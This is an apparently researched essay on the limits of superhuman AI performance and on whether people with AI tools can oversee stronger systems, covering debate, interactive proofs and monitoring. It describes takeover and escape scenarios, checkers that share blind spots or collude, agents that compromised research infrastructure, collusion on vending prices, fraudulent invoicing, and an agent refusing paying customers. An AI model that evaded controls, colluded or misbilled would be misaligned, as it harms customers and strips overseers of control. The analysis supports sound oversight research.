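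Time to think helps people a great deal. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 against some of the world's top 50 in games lasting a few minutes, but like one rated 2321 in the 90-minute games, where it still played at blitz speed. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, with plenty of time, a player rated about 2400 would be evenly matched with the rook-odds version, and one rated about 2600 with the knight-odds version. If the engine's normal strength is about 3600, giving up a knight lowers its rating by roughly a thousand points. So in chess, a big enough advantage lets the weaker side hold off a far stronger opponent, provided the weaker side has time and makes almost no mistakes. The advantage in chess is also easy to see, and the engine can't change the rules, but an overseer can't count on either condition.

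### Mathematics in 2026

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are much harder to dismiss as a special case than its results in games, because people had already chosen to work on these problems for their own reasons. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the record for a single year was four. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

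Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 questions on a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years before, but the solutions had only just been noticed. Ranking problems by mentions avoids this flaw in simpler counts, because a solution to one of the hundred problems mathematicians talk about most is unlikely to be overlooked for years.

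On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 372 results from one internal model, the largest single release. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made substantial progress on about 9 percent of them. Of the published results, 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. By the end of that week OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

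How much further AI can improve is unknown. The first 32 problems solved may have been the easiest of the hundred, in which case progress on the other 68 will slow. Failing on 91 percent of a list of major open problems also leaves room for improvement, but nobody knows how many of those problems have a proof that any mind could find.

It is also unclear how useful the results are outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some once people understand the ideas behind them. Greater intelligence can enormously improve performance on a task years before other people benefit.

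### Diagnosing difficult cases

Medicine is further from pure reasoning. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and decide what to ask or test next. The researchers turned 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations that released information only on request. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of them, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 22 percent from memory and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. On a second set of cases from emergency department records, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

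The result is impressive, but it doesn't measure headroom above the best human performance, because the physicians were generalists. 박 notes that hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams. A fair estimate would need a panel of specialists working on the same simulations. The gap was smaller on emergency cases, which are closer to a generalist's ordinary work. This suggests that part of the gap on the harder set came from the physicians' unfamiliarity with rare diseases.

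EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study did not test whether patients would do better. An earlier program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why that matters. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it did well in its developer's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the facts it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. MAI-DxO could have hidden weaknesses of a different kind, because it was tested on published cases, which are tidy accounts written by people who knew the answer. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

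AI systems have also become very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.

### Does speed explain it?

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute computers' lead in chess to speed, so they expect relatively few real-world tasks where AI can "blow past human performance" in the same way.

The odds games offer a rough test of the claim about chess. In a 40-move game, a player with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move has about 25 times as long to think as one with 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move. That extra time was worth nearly 600 rating points against Leela, or about 125 points for each doubling. If the gain continued at that rate, Carlsen would need about fifty times as long, or four days per game, to close the gap of roughly 700 points to the best engines. The gain would probably slow, because people tire and forget, but the calculation suggests that speed accounts for much of the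 engines' lead in chess.

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind built a chess network that chooses moves without looking ahead. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games, so its judgment is at least as good as a grandmaster's, but chess programs had to look ahead to get far beyond that level.

Mathematics fits this account much less well. OpenAI's results took an average of about three hours of computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert into 1 to 20 million tokens. A mathematician thinking in words at the pace of ordinary speech would need between two weeks and ten months of full-time work to produce that many. Mathematicians had spent far longer than that on the famous problems, so they should have solved them first if the model had only been doing the same kind of thinking faster.

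If the AI had relied on brute force, many of its results would also be counterexamples, since a computer can find those by trying case after case. Counterexamples made up 21 percent of OpenAI's results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the results by AI and a quarter of the results by people over the past decade. Almost all of OpenAI's results came from a single agent given a single prompt, not from a huge team of agents, according to a company statement reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

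Breadth of knowledge seems a better explanation. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, Roman Sauer describes a trick of his own that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He had used it in a paper with a colleague, and it turned up in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". A model that has read nearly everything can try the trick on any problem, including those where few people know enough of both fields to try it.

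Someone sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that limited breadth is just another human weakness that tools can fix, and that a mathematician with a good enough search engine might have found the same connections. In the diagnosis study, which gives a little evidence on this, references raised the physicians' score from 22 to 36 percent, but most of the gap remained.

Mathematics could also be one of the few exceptions they allowed for. But they expected few because they thought human limitations other than speed rarely matter much, and in mathematics those limitations evidently did matter.

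### Tasks without quick answers

Chess, mathematics and diagnosis from published cases each have a right answer or a clear result, and a system in training can get quick feedback on whether it succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in a few hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars, which went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement over two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

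People learn from feedback too. Sotala reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of occupations in which experts perform well or badly. The good performers include weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians, and the bad ones include parole officers, psychiatrists, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers. The good performers face similar tasks repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right.

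AI has made some of its largest gains in fields where people were already good. Skilled people can be much better than novices and still be far from the best possible performance. In the other fields, experienced people are often little better than novices, which could mean there is a lot left to learn or almost nothing.

Older evidence suggests some room to improve on expert judgment, but not a lot. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared the judgments of clinicians and other experts with predictions from a fixed statistical rule. The rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and experts did substantially better in only a few studies. The rules were simple and often used only a handful of facts, so these results don't show what a very capable system could do with complete records. But in the Fragile Families Challenge, elaborate methods barely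 improved on a four-variable model, which is a reason not to expect too much from better analysis alone.

For open-ended work, such as running a company or choosing a research programme, there is no evidence comparable to the chess ratings or the count of solved problems. The nearest measurements show AI at or below the level of skilled people. It roughly matches professional forecasters, and OpenAI's agents still can't finish most research tasks of a few hours on their own. These results don't show that the limit to useful intelligence in such work is low. Chess programs were worse than the best players for decades, and still hadn't surpassed them in 1990.

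Superhuman work is also harder to recognise when the only test is a person's opinion. During AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators thought its 37th move was probably a mistake. They changed their minds as the game went on, and AlphaGo won. A company given equally strange business advice might reject it and never find out whether it was good. Some of the apparent difference in AI performance between checkable and open-ended tasks may therefore come from what we can measure.

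### Headroom found so far

The best possible performance on a task is at least as good as the best a machine has achieved. The room for improvement over the best human is therefore at least the gap between the best human and the best machine.

| Task | Human performance | AI performance | Room beyond current AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Perfect | Perfect | None |
| Chess | Best rating 2882 | About 3,600 | Little from an equal start, more at odds |
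| Go | World's top-ranked player | Won after giving two stones | Unknown |
| The 100 most-discussed problems in mathematics | At most 4 solved in a year before 2026 | 32 solved in six months, during a wave of AI results | Up to 68 problems |
| Very hard diagnoses | 36% for generalists with references | 83% | At most 17 percentage points |
| Five-day hurricane tracks | Official forecasts | Up to 30% more accurate | Some, but chaos sets a limit |
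| World events | Professional forecasters | About equal | Unknown |

The rows use different units, so they can't be ranked exactly, but mathematics stands out for how fast it changed. Chess engines took decades to build their lead over people, while solutions to the most-discussed mathematical problems rose from an average of fewer than one a year to 32 in half a year.

The table doesn't show whether AI will pull as far ahead in work where results take longer to arrive. A useful test would use decisions that depend on judgment but eventually have a clear result. Drug companies, for example, choose which compounds to take into human trials, and most of those choices fail. An AI system and a team of experienced developers could each rank the same hundred compounds before the trials began. If the system's top-ranked compounds succeeded much more often than the team's, that would be strong evidence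 that there is room to do much better than people outside games, proofs and puzzles, though it would take most of a decade to collect.

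## If returns are low: people with AI tools as overseers

Running a company gives slower and less clear feedback than chess or mathematics, and extra intelligence may help less with it. If so, people might keep control of AI systems that far outperform them at narrower tasks. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made this case in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*.

### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

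Barak and Edelman think that an AI trying to take control would face people equipped with AI tools, whereas stories about AI takeover usually imagine people as they are now. They distinguish AI systems by how far ahead their goals reach. Short-term AI produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a mix of shares to hold for the next week. Long-term AI pursues goals over years and through many other people, such as raising a company's value over a decade. Nobody can be confident that a strategy for such a goal is good until someone has carried it out. Designing a bridge counts as short-term, even though the bridge has to stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before they build it.

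The contest is therefore between a long-term AI, perhaps with short-term tools of its own, and people with short-term AI. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They argue that AI could take control of the world only if powerful systems with long-term goals existed and were so much more useful in several key fields that any company or country restricted to short-term AI would fall badly behind.

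They doubt this mainly because skill matters less the further ahead one plans. Forecast errors grow with time, as they do for the weather, until the best forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. Suppose a product's monthly sales vary around an average, with 90 percent of any deviation carrying over to the next month and new random changes added each month. An analyst who knew all this could explain 81 percent of the variation in sales one month ahead, 28 percent six months ahead, 8 percent a year ahead and less than 1 percent two years ahead. By then, the analyst would do hardly better than someone who always guesses the average.

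In Barak and Edelman's account, an AI adviser recommends a decision, such as selling at a loss to gain market share, and explains how it would improve something people can measure. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy that has no short explanation, like a chess engine that gives up its queen because it has a good answer to every possible reply. The company's owners would have to follow the strategy blindly for years before they saw any benefit. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in an unpredictable world, and they doubt that company boards would accept them.

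Long-term AI should also be harder to train. If the reward comes only at the end and each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, 37 percent of attempts get through 100 steps but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short tasks, and they see no reason why this should consistently produce long-term goals. They give GPT-3 as an example of a system without such a goal. After the word "blah" has appeared ten times in a row, an eleventh is easy to predict, so a model that maximised its total score over a long text might write "blah" forever. GPT-3 doesn't, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

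The argument about training has held up less well than the rest. In 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but it has since produced much of the progress in AI. OpenAI's agents now complete about a third of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, though such tasks are still far shorter than a strategy that takes years.

Another problem with the argument from horizons is that a long-term goal doesn't always require long-term forecasts. A manager who revises the plan every month mostly needs to forecast a month ahead, where skill matters a lot. But a human manager could get the same monthly forecasts from a short-term AI. The firm run by AI would outperform the human-run firm only if the human manager decided more slowly or made worse choices.

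### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman also cite evidence about people from Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, who used military service tests to compare the cognitive scores of Swedish men in different occupations.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
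| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Leaders of companies and governments plan further ahead than doctors do, yet they score lower on cognitive ability and mostly earn more. Barak and Edelman say that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean. They also find it implausible that companies are failing to hire clever enough people, given how much companies pay.

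Some of the figures fit the theory poorly. The heads of large companies score almost the same as lawyers. Among chief executives, scores rise with company size, even though running a larger company presumably involves longer plans and more people.

A more serious weakness is that the scores show who gets a job, not how much better someone would do it with more ability. Medical schools select mainly on grades, while boards also look for experience, charm and stamina. Suppose a chief executive's performance is the sum of cognitive ability and many other independent traits, and boards pick the top one in a thousand people by performance. Those people would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in performance. If ability correlates at only 0.25 with performance, they would average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean in ability, as the heads of large Swedish companies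 do.

Returns to ability never diminish in this model. A machine that matched the average chief executive in every other trait but was ten standard deviations better in ability would perform 2.5 standard deviations better. Boards don't hire people with that much ability because there aren't any, so high pay doesn't show that more ability would be useless.

AI Impacts raised the problem of selection in 2023, noting that a trade-off between intelligence and another useful trait, such as charisma, would explain the Swedish data equally well. It also corrected the theory by pointing out that even when rules of thumb are the best anyone can do, finding good ones and knowing when to apply them can take great skill. The benefit of additional intelligence declines over long horizons, but Barak and Edelman's argument doesn't show that it falls close to zero. AI Impacts thought it unlikely that people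 with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

Small advantages can add up in business as they do in a chess match. Suppose an AI-run firm gets 55 percent of its strategic choices right and a rival with a human chief executive gets 50 percent. After 100 choices each, the AI-run firm has about a 74 percent chance of having made more good choices than its rival, and after 1,000 about a 99 percent chance. One company makes few major choices in a decade, so its owners might not notice the difference for years. A system that ran a thousand companies would benefit from the advantage much sooner.

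### AI agents in charge of a business

Nobody seems to have run Barak and Edelman's contest between two firms, but by 2026 several groups had tested AI agents as managers. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model has to deal with late deliveries, customers who demand refunds and suppliers who try to cheat it. By September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with $15,515 on average, and the record had been rising by about $822 a month. The best models kept working steadily all year and found good prices by haggling or changing suppliers.

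Models have done much worse at running real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five online businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser and email, and the models could not send unsolicited messages. All 15 businesses lost money, and *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
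|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it did very little. It applied a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Only 1.7 percent of clicks on Claude's advertisements led to purchases, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. The losses exclude the cost of running the models. But the test lasted only three days, and no people ran similar businesses under the same rules, so the losses alone don't show that the models did worse than people would have.

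Some failures are easier to judge. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs opened in April 2026 with an AI agent as manager. The agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late to get any. Within about a month it had spent over $16,000 and taken in $5,700, though part of the spending was on setup. Andon Labs attributed the ordering mistakes to the model losing track of old orders once they dropped out of the text it could take in at once.

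An agent running a shop in San Francisco had a similar problem. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the lateness policy it had written.

These results fit part of what Barak and Edelman expected. The café agent did well at jobs with a clear endpoint, such as getting a permit, and badly at managing the café as a whole. But models also fall short of skilled people on work that isn't long-term. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for employees.

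The results also provide little evidence about the theory that the future is too unpredictable for even an excellent long-term planner to do much better than a good human one. The café ran out of bread because of a mistake, not because the future was unpredictable. An ordinary manager with a notebook would have avoided the mistake, and a model with a better memory probably would too.

A fairer test would give AI agents alone and people with AI tools the same amount of money to run businesses for several years. If the agents became clearly better at daily operations but the two groups still earned about the same in the long run, that would strongly support Barak and Edelman's view.

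### Narayanan and Kapoor on power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people with AI can stay in control, but their argument doesn't depend on planning horizons. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a scenario in which AI systems become more capable, use that capability to gain power, and escape human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would rather limit the systems' power, since what a system can change in the world depends largely on what people let it do. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can stop such systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means giving the systems the right goals.

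They believe this is feasible because overseers will use AI too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. Narayanan's July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), describes a race between people with AI and AI acting alone. Narayanan thinks the people with AI can win.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action. Either the reviewer would start approving everything automatically, or the company would lose business to a competitor with fewer checks. Besides auditing and monitoring, they recommend methods that engineers already use for other complex systems. The principle of least privilege gives a system only the access its task requires, so a café agent might be able to order food but not sign a lease. A circuit breaker stops the system when some measure passes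 a safe limit. When the system malfunctions, a fail-safe makes it fall back on a fixed rule, such as repeating last week's bread order. An alarm for unusually large orders might have caught the 3,000 gloves without being smarter than the agent.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, where misalignment means that an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They argue that organisations try out new systems on minor jobs first, so a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but they regard this as an engineering problem because developers can look inside the system and use other AI systems to detect deception. Their follow-up, *A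 guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, goes further and says that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

That sounds too confident after OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure in 2026. The company stopped them, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to work, but it discovered the compromise only after it had happened, despite having some of the best AI tools in the world.

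In his keynote, Narayanan defends their framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors to themselves. He takes this possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because drug trials, regulation and chaos would still limit what such a system could do. According to a footnote in the guide, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

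It would be hard to tell when the exception applies. As Narayanan points out, "recursive self-improvement" could mean an automated search for better settings, which has existed for years, or it could mean replacing the entire worldwide community of AI researchers. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed, which falls somewhere between these. Overseers who rely on the framework would need to decide in advance what evidence would make them abandon it.

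The keynote also said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the great insights that connect unrelated fields. Three months later, OpenAI's mathematical results applied one trick to two very distant problems. These results are a reason to be careful about relying on any particular human advantage, but they don't refute the framework, which is mainly about how slowly society adopts AI.

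### Control and deference

The claim that AI can't be more capable than people with AI is nearly true by definition, since people can always do whatever the AI recommends. But people who always follow its recommendations aren't overseeing it. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and chess engines used to beat engines playing alone. There seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the people would have nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the engine.

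Overseers have real control only if they can overrule the AI without losing much, and a low ceiling on useful intelligence makes that possible. If an AI's ten-year strategy is barely better than a person's, a board loses almost nothing by rejecting any strategy it doesn't understand. In fields where AI is far ahead, an organization that refuses its advice will lose to competitors who accept it. Barak and Edelman's division of labour would therefore be fairly stable if they are right about long horizons, though it could still fail for other reasons.

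### Tools with the same faults

AI tools are useful for checking another system only if they don't fail in the same places. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of faults will get past both. If half of the faults each one misses are faults that neither can detect, slightly more than 5 percent will get past both, and adding a hundred checkers with the same blind spots wouldn't bring that below 5 percent. Checkers built from the same model as the system they check, or trained on similar data, may well share many blind spots.

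An early experiment with a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices gives a mild example. One agent ran the kiosk while another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the first agent still bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that the kiosk lost its money. A fixed list of permitted products would have limited the purchases better than the second agent did.

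The tools might also cooperate with the system they are supposed to check. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which models from three different developers ran competing simulated vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate their prices. The cooperation was not very reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, but using models from different developers did not by itself prevent the coordination.

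A system can do harm without long-term goals, even if, as Barak and Edelman would reply, short-term tools have no reason to join a long-term plot. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. One sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers cancelled the invoices.

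Checkers also have to be reliable, and reliability has improved slowly. Narayanan's team looked at about two years of new models from three leading companies and found that accuracy rose substantially, but reliability rose only five to ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time might always succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. An overseer can give the first kind of agent only the tasks it can do. According to Narayanan, the usual benchmarks don't distinguish between the two.

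### Too many to review

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that human-level systems could overpower humanity through numbers alone. Training a model takes far more computing than running it. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI, around 2036, could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Those copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

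More recent figures are smaller but still large. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million hours of human work every hour. If checking took a hundredth as long as doing the work, it would require 100,000 reviewers on duty at all times, or more than 400,000 employees working 40-hour weeks. Reviewing a random 1 percent of the work would take about 4,000 employees, but they would miss any single harmful action 99 percent of the time.

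Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the systems want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate, and leaves the reasons for other essays. Without that assumption, a large number of systems is more like a workforce too big to supervise than an enemy army. Karnofsky also considers the reply that people could switch off the computers. The systems might prevent this by paying people to rent servers for them, or by appearing to do their normal work while using a company's computers for something else. These steps are speculative. They would be harder to carry out if overseers limited the number of copies from the start, but companies have a strong financial incentive to run more.

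Narayanan and Kapoor's methods don't need 400,000 reviewers, because permissions and circuit breakers apply to every copy automatically. But monitoring on that scale would have to rely mostly on other AI systems, so it becomes more important that the monitoring tools don't share the faults of the systems they watch. Karnofsky's scenario is most dangerous when the AI systems people use for help join the others.

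### One dangerous field

Low ceilings in most fields wouldn't protect people if AI had a large advantage in one sufficiently dangerous field. Suppose there were ten such fields, each with an independent 10 percent chance of allowing performance far above the human level. There would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one did. Low ceilings on average are therefore of limited reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study.

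Hacking is the most worrying field for oversight, because permissions, logs and circuit breakers are mostly software. A system able to break into the computers that enforce its limits could remove those limits, even if it were no better than a person at strategy or persuasion. Barak and Edelman's theory is no reason to worry less, since a break-in is a short-term task with a clear result, and they list hacking among the fields where they expect AI to surpass people.

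Their answer is to use AI tools to prevent attacks, for example by helping engineers prove that sensitive software is secure. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders can search their own systems for weaknesses and fix them before an attacker finds them. This should work well against outside attackers with weaker tools. It is harder when the possible attacker is a company's own newest model, because that model may also be the company's best tool for finding weaknesses, and the company would have to trust it to report them all.

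## Checking work one could not have done

The verification gap is how much easier it is to check work than to produce it. The gap is wide for a weakness that a model reports, because people can test for it, but narrow for a claim that the model has no other weaknesses. Overseers who are less able than the system they supervise depend on work that is much easier to check than to produce, and on methods that can make other work easier to check.

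### Wide gaps and reversed gaps

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas proved that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but his method didn't reveal its factors. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Cole showed that they are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Cole later said that finding them had taken three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm the answer in a few minutes, without knowing how Cole found it.

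The gap between finding and checking is even wider for formal proofs. A proof may take centuries to find, but once it is written in a language such as Lean, a fairly small program can check it, because every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules.

Finding a hidden flaw in a large program can be harder than putting it there, because someone hiding a flaw needs only one good place for it, while a reviewer has to look everywhere. In 2024 a contributor who had spent more than two years earning other developers' trust hid a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux computers. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it only because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He was lucky to find it, and testing is not a reliable alternative. If a back door opens only for one particular 64-bit code, trying a billion codes a second could take up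 to about 585 years to find it.

A ten-year policy is also harder to check than to produce. A capable adviser could write a plausible plan for reforming a pension system in an afternoon, but its results would take a decade to appear. Overseers who have to decide before then can only examine the reasons for the plan, and it may be much easier to make those reasons persuasive than correct.

### Random questions

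A checker can sometimes test a claim without being able to judge it directly. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty right answers in a row should therefore convince the man that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

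Computer scientists call this kind of exchange between a weak verifier and a strong prover an interactive proof. In 1990 Carsten Lund and colleagues found a way to use random questions on much harder problems, including some where no short proof is known. For example, a prover might claim that a SAT problem with 100 variables has no solution, meaning that no choice of true or false for each variable meets all the conditions. There are 2^100 possible choices, which is too many to try.

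The verifier first turns the conditions into a polynomial, g, using 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "x or y", for example, becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), and multiplying all the conditions together gives a g that equals 1 for choices that meet every condition and 0 for the rest. The prover's claim is then that the sum of g over all 2^100 choices is 0. They test it as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, g₁(X), and says that it is the sum of g over the other 99 variables when the first variable is X.
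2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random number r₁ from a very large range and asks the prover to justify the value g₁(r₁), which is a claim about a sum over only 99 variables.
4. They repeat this for each remaining variable. After 100 rounds there is nothing left to add up, and the verifier calculates g(r₁, …, r₁₀₀) directly.

If the original claim is false, the prover must send a false g₁ to pass the check in step 2. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the false g₁ almost certainly gives the wrong value at r₁, and the prover must defend another false claim in the next round. If each variable appears in at most ten conditions and the random numbers come from a range larger than 2^100, the chance that a false claim passes all 100 rounds is less than one in 10^27.

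Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. This matters for oversight because the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or match its ability. But the method requires a question that someone can write as a formula, and nobody knows how to write "Is this plan safe?" as one.

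### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to make up for what a human judge can't see. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" in this kind of debate.

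One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 10^100, and gives separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the halves add up to the overall total but that total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 333 splits, they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and test whether that number is prime, although no computer could finish the whole count.

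Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which the judge is any method that runs in polynomial time. A judge working alone can solve problems in P, and one who checks a single proposed answer can handle NP. Each further reply extends the range of problems, and if the number of replies can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate with optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE. Interactive proofs reach the same class with one prover, but they require the judge's reasoning to be written as a formula. Debate needs only the judge's verdict on the last small point, so a person could in principle be the judge.

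A small experiment gave the idea some support. A simple program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit 59.4 percent of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the program was right 88.9 percent of the time. The debater arguing for the false digit had to name that digit at the start, and did much better without this rule.

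The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a version of debate in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could check. For a large program, that would mean explaining every line in advance.

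### Flaws that neither debater can find

Splitting a question into parts has a weakness that *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) calls the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a claim into pieces so that one of them must be false but nobody can tell which. Barnes and Christiano's team encountered this while running debates between people, before anyone had a theory of it.

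Mathematicians were in this position with 2^67 − 1 between 1876 and 1903, when they knew from Lucas's proof that it was not prime but did not know its factors. Suppose Alice had claimed during that time that it was prime. She could have divided the possible factors up to its square root into ten groups and claimed that none of the groups contained a factor. Bob would have known that one of these ten claims was false, but he would have had to pick which one, then find the false claim among ten smaller ones, and so on. He would almost certainly have lost the debate despite being right, and Alice would not have needed to know the factors to win.

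*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She is rewarded in proportion to his error if she is right and penalised if she is wrong. They continue with that part, and in the last round a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

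In the example, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true, while saying that exactly one of them is false. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates good enough to stop Alice from gaining much by lying, without working too much harder than she does. But the bound on this effort rises very steeply with the number of parts. Going from two parts per round to ten multiplies it by about 80 million.

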